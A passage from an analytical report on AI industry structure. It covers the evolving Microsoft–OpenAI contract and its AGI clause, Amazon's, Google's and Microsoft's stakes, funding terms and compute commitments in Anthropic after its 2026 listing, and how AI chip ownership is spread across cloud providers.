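OpenAI's largest obligation is its commitment to spend $250bn on Azure, which 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) still cited at the end of October 2026. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft earned $10bn from OpenAI in the three months to September. At that rate, OpenAI would need more than six years to spend $250bn, even if all of that income counted towards the commitment. It would take longer in practice, because the income also includes Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI can rent computers from other companies, but it will have to pay for them on top of what it owes Microsoft.

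The commitment also does not guarantee that OpenAI will get capacity exactly when it wants it. In the risk factors of its annual report, Microsoft (2026) warns investors that it may change how it allocates scarce capacity and that many of its AI partners are also its competitors. The warning does not single out OpenAI, but OpenAI is both a partner and a competitor.

The last restriction is that OpenAI has to launch its products on Azure before any other cloud, unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what the products need. Foley paraphrases this to mean that Microsoft is unable or unwilling, which would free OpenAI to launch elsewhere as soon as Microsoft said no. The literal wording is narrower because it requires both conditions. If Azure could not yet run a new product but Microsoft chose to add what was missing, OpenAI might have to wait, and the companies have not said for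 how long.

On either reading, Microsoft cannot keep a product off the market simply by refusing to support it when Azure lacks the capabilities, but it might be able to delay the product. A delay of a few days would matter little, but leading models can stay ahead of their rivals for only a few months, so OpenAI could lose much of its advantage during a long delay.

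## What did the AGI clause do, and why was it removed?

Microsoft's licence let it use and sell the models that OpenAI built on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), but the AGI clause excluded AGI itself. The two companies weakened the clause in October 2025 by extending the licence to models built after AGI. In April 2026, they stopped tying OpenAI's payments to whether it had reached AGI.

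### What the licence left out

OpenAI said in its July 2019 announcement that it needed a lot of money for computing power. It planned to raise the money by licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft rather than by building a product, which it said would change its focus. Microsoft could earn a return from these technologies, while OpenAI, which was controlled by a non-profit, would decide what to do with AGI.

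Microsoft's licence then grew with each investment. *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* quotes filings by lawyers for Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who sued both companies. According to the filings, the 2019 licence covered a single model, the 2021 licence covered every model OpenAI developed during the contract except AGI, and the 2023 licence covered all of OpenAI's intellectual property except AGI. Musk's lawyers had reason to make Microsoft's rights sound broad, but if they are right, by 2023 AGI was the only important technology that OpenAI could keep from Microsoft.

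### Two tests for AGI

The OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* quotes almost the same words from the 2019 contract, which became public as a trial exhibit.

This definition is hard to apply. The Reuters column *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* notes that the economic value of many jobs is hard to define, and asks whether anyone could measure a system's performance before companies had put it to work.

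The 2023 contract reportedly added a financial test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100bn in total. The Information reported this in December 2024, as quoted in Willison (2026), *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

Court documents help to explain the figure. According to Musk's lawyers, Microsoft could earn up to 20 times its first investment of $1bn, and six times each of its next two, of $2bn and $10bn. The total is $92bn ($20bn + $12bn + $60bn). GeekWire reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave the company's board the same total in January 2023. Other early investors presumably account for the rest of the figure.

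Microsoft's limit was also due to rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would have taken it to about $159bn by 2027. If the AGI test used the same limit, OpenAI would have had to meet a higher target each year.

A sum of money is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but the test relied on a forecast of what OpenAI's systems could earn. It was also a poor measure of capability, because OpenAI could earn $100bn from many modest products, or build a system that outperformed people at most work before earning much from it. The test mainly protected Microsoft's investment, since OpenAI could withhold AGI only once it was able to pay its early investors in full.

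### Who could declare AGI?

Before October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025). Ticong (2025) says in *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* that the decision belonged to OpenAI's board.

Accounts differ on the role of the profit test. Ticong describes it as a second way to trigger the clause, separate from a declaration by the board. The Information describes it as a condition that OpenAI had to meet before it could declare AGI. The companies have not published the 2023 contract, so it is unclear which is right. Microsoft reportedly feared that OpenAI would declare AGI too early, which suggests that Microsoft did not expect the profit test to prevent this.

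According to Futurism's retelling of a Wall Street Journal report, Altman thought OpenAI was close to being able to declare AGI, while Nadella doubted that anyone could reach it.

Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, but it had some influence over who joined it. In November 2023, after the board had fired Altman, Microsoft executives discussed possible new directors with him while he negotiated his return. GeekWire reports that Nadella objected to two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views, and that the board could have ignored those views.

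### The October 2025 version

OpenAI's October 2025 announcement set out these terms:

- If OpenAI declares AGI, an independent panel of experts has to verify the declaration.
- Microsoft's rights to models and products run through 2032 and include models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".
- Microsoft's rights to research, meaning OpenAI's confidential methods for developing models, end when the panel verifies AGI or after 2030, whichever comes first.
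- If Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI has declared it, Microsoft's models are subject to compute thresholds. The companies set these well above the size of the systems that trained the leading models of the time.
- The revenue share continues until the panel verifies AGI.
- Microsoft's licence and Azure's right to host the API remain exclusive until AGI.

Because of the panel, OpenAI could not end its payments just by declaring AGI. But the panel's only announced task was to check a declaration OpenAI had already made. If OpenAI had built AGI and chosen not to declare it, Microsoft had no announced way to bring the question to the panel. The announcement also did not name the experts or say who would choose them, as *OpenAI has an AGI problem* pointed out.

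Ticong reads the compute thresholds as upper limits on the size of Microsoft's models, which would have stopped Microsoft from reaching AGI first by combining OpenAI's technology with a much larger training run. The announcement applied the thresholds only to models that used OpenAI's technology, so Microsoft could build a model of any size from scratch.

### If OpenAI declares AGI in 2027

Suppose that OpenAI declares AGI in 2027, that it has met any required profit test, and that any required panel agrees by the end of the year. The consequences for Microsoft depend heavily on which contract applies.

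| | 2023 terms | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | OpenAI's board | OpenAI, then the panel | No decision needed |
| Models from before AGI | Keeps | Keeps through 2032 | Keeps through 2032 |
| AGI and later models | Loses | Keeps through 2032 | Keeps through 2032 |
| Exclusive licence | No exclusive right to AGI | Loses in 2027 | Lost in April 2026 |
| Research methods | Loses those that count as AGI technology | Loses in 2027 instead of after 2030 | Not announced |
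| Payments from OpenAI's revenue | Unclear | Lose their basis in 2027 | Continue through 2030, up to a limit |
| Using OpenAI's technology to build AGI | Barred before the declaration | No compute thresholds after the declaration | Not announced |

Under the 2023 terms, Microsoft could keep OpenAI's older models in its Copilot assistants but could not replace them with AGI. OpenAI could license AGI to Google or refuse to license it to anyone. Microsoft would still have its claim on OpenAI's profits, which was separate from the licence.

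The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* contradicts this, citing a source who told The Information that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. If so, Microsoft would lose no technology in 2027, and the clause was much weaker than most accounts suggest.

Under the October 2025 terms, if the panel verified that OpenAI had achieved AGI, Microsoft would keep its rights to the technology but lose its share of OpenAI's revenue. If OpenAI earned a hypothetical $50bn a year and paid Microsoft the reported 20%, its payments would be $10bn a year. Verification at the end of 2027 would then save OpenAI $30bn by the end of 2030, ignoring Microsoft's payments to OpenAI. If the panel rejected the declaration, OpenAI would have to keep paying.

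Under the April 2026 terms, an AGI declaration changes none of the rights or payments the companies have announced. According to GeekWire, The Information later reported that OpenAI's payments are capped at $38bn.

The April announcement doesn't mention the panel, the research methods or the compute thresholds. Field reports in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead* that the panel no longer exists. That is probably right, but if so, it is unclear whether Microsoft's access to research methods lasts through 2030 or ends on other terms.

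### Did the clause protect OpenAI's independence?

The clause would have given OpenAI sole control of its technology once it reached AGI, when control would matter most. In a 2023 text message, Musk wrote that he feared Microsoft would have "de facto control over AGI", according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*. The clause directly addressed that fear by excluding AGI from Microsoft's licence. Without the exclusion, Microsoft could have deployed AGI even if OpenAI's board thought it unsafe.

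The protection would work only if the companies could agree on when it applied. Reuters compares the clause to catastrophe bonds, which pass the cost of disasters such as hurricanes from insurers to investors. Vague terms in early bonds led to disputes, including a five-year legal fight after a hurricane in 2008. Later bonds therefore used triggers anyone could observe, such as wind speed at a particular place. Nobody has an equivalent measurement for AGI. Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI", but OpenAI made no formal declaration.

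The vagueness also let outsiders dispute in court whether OpenAI had reached AGI. In 2024, Musk argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was already AGI. Siegler explains that this would have voided at least part of Microsoft's deal. He doubted that anyone really believed GPT-4 was AGI, but without a concrete definition, a jury might have had to decide. The trial did not settle the question, because the jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

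The clause also gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI too early and Microsoft a financial reason to deny that it had arrived. This was a serious flaw if anyone hoped to use the declaration as a reliable sign of how capable AI had become. The panel would have reduced the problem on OpenAI's side if its members were independent.

A bigger weakness was that the clause covered only technology rights, and OpenAI also needed computers. If OpenAI's board had declared AGI in 2023, Microsoft would have lost its rights to the technology, but OpenAI would still have needed Microsoft's data centres to run it. The clause would have been more useful after October 2025, when OpenAI could rent computers anywhere, but by then Microsoft's licence covered models built after AGI.

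The clause was probably valuable mainly as a bargaining chip. OpenAI could threaten to end Microsoft's access to its technology, but Microsoft could block OpenAI's restructuring. GeekWire found that Microsoft's first investment had given it approval rights over major changes to OpenAI's structure, and a Microsoft executive testified that these rights covered the 2025 restructuring. In the October deal, Microsoft approved the new structure and OpenAI gave up the right to withhold AGI.

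### Why the companies removed it

The companies have not explained in detail why they dropped the remaining AGI terms. OpenAI's April announcement presented the new agreement as simpler and more predictable, and Field connects the change to OpenAI's reported plans to go public and to sell more to businesses. Investors can estimate the cost of payments that have a fixed limit and end in 2030 much more easily than the cost of payments that end at an event nobody can define.

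Microsoft had its own reasons to want the clause removed. Under the original terms, it could have lost access to new models just when its products depended on them most. Nadella testified that Microsoft had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" and that he wanted to secure access to the technology it was paying for. In an April 2022 email, he worried that Microsoft would become the next IBM and OpenAI the next Microsoft. IBM had chosen Microsoft to supply software for its early personal computers, and Microsoft later became the more powerful company.

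The change also had a downside for everyone else because, as Field notes, OpenAI may now never have to say whether it has reached AGI. Under the October terms, OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI, and outside experts would have checked the claim.

### Is a licensee a separate pole?

Microsoft's licence could make it a second centre of power in frontier AI, because Microsoft can deploy frontier AI without OpenAI's permission. Or the licence could tie both companies to one technology, so that counting them separately would overstate the number of independent developers.

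The licence gives Microsoft much more security than an ordinary customer has. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had acquired. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* proposed to end access on 12 November, about eleven weeks later, and described this as the longest notice the contract provided. OpenAI has no announced right to cut off Microsoft like this, and Microsoft has rights to the model weights.

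But deployment is only half of the definition of a pole. If OpenAI stopped developing new models, the licence would give Microsoft nothing newer to deploy. The October terms counted models meant only for internal use as research, and Microsoft's rights to research were due to end by 2030 at the latest. After that, OpenAI could also keep its best models for internal use and give Microsoft only the weaker ones it turned into products.

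If OpenAI and Microsoft were the only companies deploying frontier models, with equal shares, the similarity-adjusted count would be 2 if they were independent and 1 if they acted as one. The count would be close to 2 when measuring who can release a model, because OpenAI could refuse to sell a model for some use while Microsoft allowed it, but close to 1 when measuring whose research determines what the models can do. A serious flaw in an OpenAI model could also affect both companies' customers.

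Microsoft would become a fully independent developer if it could build its own frontier models. *Microsoft's AI Chief Insists He's Not Posting Thirst Traps on Main* (Dellinger, 2026) describes the company's aim as reaching superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, without OpenAI. But in August 2026 Microsoft's business still relied heavily on OpenAI, according to an estimate based on its filings and reported in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026).

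A licensee should therefore not count as an independent developer just because it holds another company's models. Microsoft should count only if its own models would stay at the frontier after OpenAI stopped supplying new ones. The licence could help Microsoft reach that point by giving it good products to sell and technology to learn from while its own researchers catch up. It could also make catching up seem less urgent, since Microsoft can sell OpenAI's models through 2032 even if its own fall behind.

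## What do Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold in Anthropic?

Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic, but they cannot vote their shares. Microsoft appears to own much less. The three companies also have power over Anthropic through funding and contracts. Amazon and Google have promised it further funding on certain conditions, and Anthropic must pay the three companies at least $278.5bn for computing by 2036, whether or not it uses that computing.

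These terms are easier to check than the ones between Microsoft and OpenAI, because Anthropic had to publish a prospectus before it could sell shares to the public. It filed the first version on 26 October 2026, amended it three times in November and issued the final version on 19 November, the day trading began. Investors can sue a company over false statements in a prospectus, so it is better evidence than a press release. Anthropic also filed 33 exhibits, including financing agreements with Amazon, Google and the chipmaker Broadcom. However, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic blacked out many of the commercial terms. These include the revenue targets behind Google's funding and the amounts of capacity behind Amazon's.

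### Who has the votes

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly "strategic business partners" | None, unless the law requires it | Same as Class A |
| F | A company set up by the seven co-founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the total | None |
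| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The single Class F share gives the founders 50.1% of the vote in general shareholder decisions, including elections for the board seats that the Trust does not fill. That percentage stays the same however many new shares Anthropic issues, so the company can keep selling stock to pay for computing without the founders losing their majority.

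The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees who are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic. It chooses most of the directors, so the founders cannot choose the whole board themselves. But Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that the founders could overrule the Trust if they had the employees' support, and that the Trust would run the company once enough founders had left. On this reading, any struggle for control would be among the founders, the staff and the Trust, and Amazon and Google would have no vote.

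Some smaller provisions support the same conclusion. According to Rijo, employees lose their Class E stock if they join a competitor, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, can vote the shares held by two charities.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold Class N shares, which carry no votes except where the law requires them. That exception is probably narrow. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, generally lets a class of shareholders vote on changes that would harm that class's own rights. Class N shares generally turn into Class A shares, which carry votes, when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer.

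Amazon and Google, the two largest investors, would not control Anthropic even if their shares carried votes. If every Class N share had one vote and the founders kept their 50.1%, the two companies would together hold roughly 14% of the votes. They could make their objections public, but the founders could still outvote all other shareholders combined.

### How much they own

The stakes changed slightly during the listing. The 17 November amendment projected 14.7% for Amazon and 13.7% for Google, assuming a share price of $74. Anthropic set the price at $83 the next day. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, gives 14.6% and 13.4%, based on the final prospectus.

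Google's percentage fell because it had agreed to spend a fixed $10bn, which bought fewer shares at the higher price. Both percentages then fell slightly further when the banks running the sale used their option to buy 147 million extra shares, as Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November. Dividing the same holdings by the larger number of shares gives about 14.5% for Amazon and 13.3% for Google.

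Amazon's financing agreements also limit its ownership of Anthropic to 12%, and Google's limit its ownership to 14.99%. Each investor can waive its own limit, so the limits do little to protect Anthropic and probably exist mainly for the investors' benefit. Amazon and Google may want to avoid holdings large enough to attract regulators' attention or change how they have to account for the investment.

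Amazon chose not to waive its 12% limit for the listing, yet it owns well over 12% of the shares. The agreement probably also counts some shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued, such as those it owes to employees. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares would be 12% of about 16.1 billion. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives totals of 13.2 billion shares outstanding after the offering and about 18.1 billion when every promised share is included.

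The limit also constrains Amazon less than it seems to, because Amazon still holds convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. It bought them in 2023 and 2024, and before the listing they could convert into 1.84 billion shares at an average of about $3.37 each. About 293 million of those shares fitted under the limit. The notes for the rest became "rollover notes", which convert at the end of each quarter as room opens up. Room would open up if Anthropic issued new shares, and presumably also if Amazon sold some of its own.

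If all the notes converted, Amazon would own 23.6% of Anthropic. This figure better measures how much Amazon gains when Anthropic does well, because the notes rise in value along with the shares. The limit delays Amazon's ownership of those shares, but Amazon still gets most of the financial benefit.

Microsoft's total holding is harder to establish. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $5bn, while Anthropic committed to buy $30bn of computing from Azure, according to The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic*. Microsoft bought another $1bn of Class N shares at the listing, which is less than 0.1% of the company. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that the prospectus defines principal shareholders by their voting stock. The cloud providers' large non-voting stakes are therefore missing from the sections where a reader would normally look for them.

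### What Amazon and Google could withhold

Google agreed in March 2026 to buy about $10bn of non-voting preferred shares and to provide up to $20bn more on request until December 2030. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the conditions from the October filing. Access to the money depends on certain computing agreements with third parties and on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months. If Anthropic misses a revenue target, Google can postpone the funding tied to that target.

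Anthropic had not drawn any of the $20bn by the end of June, and it has historically exceeded the targets. But Google sells its Gemini models to many of the businesses Anthropic wants as customers. If Google won enough of them to push Anthropic below a target, Google could hold back money just when Anthropic's sales were weak.

Google had an option to buy $10bn of shares alongside Anthropic's public offering, and any purchase would reduce the $20bn it had promised by up to the same amount. Google used the option in full, so about $10bn of the promise should remain. The $10bn it paid in November therefore did not add to the original promise, but Anthropic received the money earlier and without having to ask.

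Amazon bought about $5bn of preferred shares under its own agreement, signed in April. It also offered to invest up to $15bn more, in $5bn steps, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under the two companies' commercial contracts. Amazon supplies that capacity, so a delay in its data centres might also delay its investment, though the blacked-out terms make this impossible to confirm. The offer expires 30 months after a "liquidity event", according to Amazon's July quarterly report, quoted in *Anthropic IPO Preview*. If that includes the November listing, the offer ends in May 2029.

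Amazon's total investment so far is less clear. The $8bn from its earlier deals and April's $5bn add up to $13bn, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) cites $18bn from Amazon's accounts. The Next Web reported that the April deal was worth up to $25bn. If $15bn of that remained to be invested in July and $5bn had gone on the preferred shares, Amazon must have invested another $5bn, which would explain the difference.

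Google and Amazon could still withhold about $25bn of the money they have promised Anthropic. Losing that much would have been decisive in 2023, when Anthropic was raising a few billion dollars at a time, but it matters much less now. Anthropic had $131bn on hand according to its October filing. It then raised, before fees, $91.6bn from its public offering and $26bn from a private sale of Class N shares to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other chip companies. The $25bn is about a tenth of that total, so losing it would probably not stop Anthropic from training its next model.

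### Amazon's right to keep customers' money

Amazon has another financial right through its older notes, which had a face value of $6.2bn before the listing. If a note reaches its repayment date without converting, Anthropic has to repay it. Under the terms in the October filing, Amazon can choose repayment in cash or by "set-off", which means subtracting the debt from money that Amazon owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements.

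Suppose Anthropic owes Amazon $5bn on the notes, and Amazon owes Anthropic $3bn under those agreements. Amazon can keep the $3bn and claim the other $2bn from Anthropic. If Anthropic were running out of cash, Amazon would recover most of its loan immediately, while other lenders waited to be paid.

Amazon has little reason to use set-off while the shares are valuable, because it gains far more by converting the notes. At the listing price of $83, a share was worth nearly 25 times the $3.37 conversion price. Set-off protects Amazon if Anthropic collapses, but gives it hardly any influence while Anthropic is healthy.

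### What Anthropic has to spend

The minimum spending commitments involve much larger sums, and they grew between the first and final versions of the prospectus:

| Cloud provider | October filing | Final prospectus | Period ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | About $114.5bn | About $121.3bn | July 2033 |
| Amazon | $110.0bn | $110.0bn | April 2036 |
| Microsoft | $44.9bn | $47.2bn | June 2033 (May 2033 in October) |
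| Total | $269.4bn | $278.5bn | |

Google's figure had already risen by 2 November, when Sean reported a total of $276.2bn for the three providers. Microsoft's minimum was still $44.9bn then, and Cape Fear Advisors give the higher amount from the final prospectus. Anthropic has also agreed to buy capacity based on Google's TPU chips from Google and other companies between 2028 and 2031, which it expects to cost another $125bn to $150bn.

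If Anthropic spends less than the minimum at Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference, with some exceptions, so moving existing work elsewhere is expensive. Amazon's minimum averages about $11bn a year. Suppose it were $11bn every year and Anthropic moved $4bn of work to another cloud provider, leaving $7bn at Amazon. Anthropic would pay the new provider $4bn and still owe Amazon $4bn for computing it had not used.

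The commitments restrict Anthropic much less while it is growing, because it can send new work to other suppliers and still use everything it has promised to buy. The prospectus put Anthropic's total computing commitments at $895.4bn in early November, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The three cloud minimums make up less than a third of that.

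Anthropic's revenue also seems high enough for now to cover the Google and Amazon minimums, which together average about $27.5bn a year. Its revenue was $17.0bn in the third quarter of 2026, or $68bn at an annual rate. But the minimums would not fall if revenue did, and Anthropic has many other bills.

According to Zinner, Anthropic can end any of the three agreements only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. It can also cancel parts of the Microsoft agreement if Microsoft never delivers the capacity. By comparison, either Anthropic or SpaceXAI can end their capacity rental agreements on 90 days' notice after an initial period.

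However, the suppliers cannot collect everything at once because, as Sean notes, Anthropic pays only as they deliver capacity. If Google disliked a new Claude model, it could not threaten to demand $121.3bn immediately. The contract entitles Google to payment but gives it no say over what Anthropic trains or releases.

That could change if Anthropic were unable to pay its suppliers and had to ask them for lower minimums or more time. They could ask for something in return, such as exclusive rights to sell Claude or a say in Anthropic's decisions. Microsoft was in a similar position in 2025, when OpenAI needed its approval to restructure.

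If Anthropic missed a payment, Amazon and Google would have reasons to be lenient. Pushing Anthropic into bankruptcy would destroy the value of their shares, and at the listing price Amazon's shares were worth more than its entire minimum contract. But the shares would probably have fallen a long way by then, which would weaken the incentive to be lenient. Microsoft has the smallest stake of the three and could be the toughest creditor, because that stake appears to be small compared with the $47.2bn that Anthropic owes it.

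### Suppliers that are also competitors

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". It says the resulting conflicts of interest are hard to predict or control.

One risk is that the cloud providers may put their own computing needs first, or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". This is realistic because Amazon and Microsoft both own shares in OpenAI and supply it with computing, and Google needs chips for Gemini. Microsoft warns of the same risk, as a supplier, in its annual report.

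The contracts offer only limited protection against this. If a supplier fails to deliver, Anthropic may not have to pay for the missing capacity, and it could end the agreement if the failure is serious enough. Neither remedy provides chips, so if a training run has to wait three months for computers, Anthropic could lose its lead over a competitor even if it gets all its money back. A supplier could also cause a shorter delay that isn't serious enough to let Anthropic end the agreement.

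The other concern is that the cloud providers may learn enough about Anthropic's operations to help their own competing products. They can see its prices and commercial terms on the platforms where they sell Claude, which would help their sales teams decide how far to undercut it. Because they supply its computers, they can presumably also see when Anthropic suddenly needs much more capacity, and might guess that a large training run is under way. But seeing how much computing Anthropic uses does not give them its model weights or research methods, and Anthropic's warning does not mean that they have access to those.

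Lina Khan, who opened the FTC's inquiry into these partnerships when she led the agency, said in the week of the listing that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that worried regulators. The prospectus supports her view that the conflicts exist. It is weaker evidence that they have caused harm, because companies list many possible problems in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits if one happens. Both warnings are about what the cloud providers may do, and neither is an accusation that Amazon, Google or Microsoft has already held back chips or misused information.

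## Who owns the computers, and how far does using several clouds reduce dependence?

A cloud provider that holds back chips from an AI developer does much less damage if the developer can get them elsewhere. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use, but by late 2026 each had contracts with at least four suppliers. Those contracts protect them against losing access to all of it at once. Replacing one large supplier quickly would still be hard, because different chips need different software and few suppliers have much capacity to spare.

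### Who owns the chips

The 71% is an estimate by Epoch AI, which calls these five companies hyperscalers because they have the largest data-centre fleets. Their share was 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owned the most computing power, equal to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly a quarter of the world total. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computers they rented abroad.

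There is no public register of AI chips, so Epoch AI uses company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports to estimate how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have delivered. It then divides them among the buyers. To add up different chips, it compares each one's top speed at low-precision arithmetic with that of an H100. Google's TPUv7 chip is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100s. This method ignores differences in memory and software, which can also affect how well a chip performs in practice.

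The estimates are uncertain. Google's own TPU chips provide almost 4 million of its 5 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 3.1 million to 4.5 million. Epoch AI gives no interval for the 71%, and warns in its methodology that a missing interval does not imply confidence. Epoch AI also usually counts chips when the chipmaker records the sale, which can be months before they are running in a data centre. The rise since early 2024 is probably more reliable than either percentage, because Epoch AI used the same method for both dates.

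Developers cannot rent all of that 71%. Meta has no cloud division, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft use some of their chips for their own AI models and products. Microsoft also rents chips from neoclouds, which are smaller cloud companies focused on AI, and rents them out to its own customers. CoreWeave is the largest of these companies.

### Who uses them

Epoch AI counts a rented chip as the cloud company's, so OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear in the ownership figures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025:

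| Developer | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta's AI division | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together they used about 6.1 million, or roughly 30% of a world total of about 20 million. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders do not know how their parent companies divide chips between AI research and other uses. OpenAI has published its power capacity, which grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew faster, about 17-fold, because newer chips do more with each unit of power.

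OpenAI used about as much compute as Google DeepMind despite owning almost none of it, so renting had not left it with less. Owning matters more in a shortage, because Google could move chips from search, advertising or cloud customers to its next Gemini model if it accepted the lost income, while OpenAI would have to find a company willing to sell it more compute. On the central estimates, DeepMind used about a third of Google's compute, which leaves about two thirds in other uses.

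These figures are a year old, and OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded since. OpenAI committed to spending about $50bn on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

### OpenAI's suppliers beyond Azure

Microsoft began giving up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI in January 2025, and OpenAI has since ordered computing from most of Microsoft's competitors:

| Supplier | Known commitment | What it covers |
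|---|---|---|
| Oracle | About $300bn over roughly five years, as The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 | Data centres, including Stargate sites |
| Microsoft | $250bn | Azure |
| Amazon | $138bn | AWS, including about two gigawatts of Trainium chips |
| CoreWeave | Up to $22.4bn, as CoreWeave announced in September 2025 | Mainly Nvidia chips |
| Google | Undisclosed | Google Cloud |

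Stargate, OpenAI's venture with SoftBank, Oracle and MGX, planned to spend up to $500bn by 2029. By September 2025, its planned sites totalled nearly seven gigawatts, more than three times OpenAI's capacity at the end of that year. OpenAI reportedly owns 40% of the venture, but that does not mean it owns the computers. At the first site, in Abilene, Texas, other companies are developing the data centres and leasing them to Oracle, which supplies OpenAI with computing.

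The effective number, one divided by the sum of squared shares, can count suppliers as well as developers. OpenAI's four known commitments give it an effective number of about 2.9 suppliers, up from 1 in 2023, when it could use only Azure. But much of the capacity behind these commitments does not exist yet. Epoch AI listed CoreWeave as one of OpenAI's three main suppliers in 2026, even though CoreWeave has only 3% of the committed money.

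OpenAI has also made deals with chipmakers. AMD agreed to supply up to six gigawatts of its chips, and Broadcom is to supply ten gigawatts of custom hardware. These orders could make OpenAI less dependent on Nvidia, but a data center operator still has to house and power the chips.

### Anthropic's suppliers beyond the three clouds

Anthropic relied mainly on Google and Amazon until 2026, when demand for Claude grew faster than it had expected. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Wall Street Journal report on a draft of Anthropic's prospectus. In the draft, Anthropic disclosed that it had sought more capacity than its big cloud partners were willing to provide, and that they increasingly saw it as a competitor.

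Anthropic found much of the extra capacity at SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, another competitor. The first deal was worth nearly $45bn, at $1.25bn a month until May 2029, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By October, Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5bn on SpaceX's Nvidia chips through deals running into 2029. Zinner reports that payments should reach about $3.1bn a month once SpaceX completes delivery, which Anthropic expected in December 2026.

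Neither company has to keep the arrangement going that long. The initial periods of the two agreements end in January and March 2027, after which either side can leave on 90 days' notice. Anthropic could therefore lose all of this capacity by the end of May 2027. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, on the original deal: "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's." SpaceX has its own use for the chips. According to its prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), it was training its Grok 5 model at one of the two sites where it rents capacity to Anthropic.

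PitchBook's analyst note *Anthropic* (2026) raised the company's "compute independence" score from 5 to 8 after the first SpaceX deal, on the grounds that a contracted cost is easier to analyse than a changing market price. But more predictable costs don't make Anthropic more independent. The note itself points out that SpaceX competes with Anthropic and can leave the deal on 90 days' notice.

Anthropic may already depend heavily on SpaceX. In the third quarter of 2026, it received $5.0bn of computing under short-term commitments, about half of its compute and infrastructure bill. SpaceX earned almost exactly the same amount from a customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, note that neither company's filings connect the two figures, but the close match suggests that they refer to the same computing.

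Broadcom works with Google on TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. In *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, Rijo (2026) reports that the Broadcom contracts are worth $161.2bn. Broadcom has also agreed to accept up to $42bn of notes, which are promises to pay later, instead of cash rent. Anthropic cannot draw the $42bn as cash. Rijo reports that the notes normally carry 9% annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic paid $1bn of rent this way, it would owe about $1.43bn after four years.

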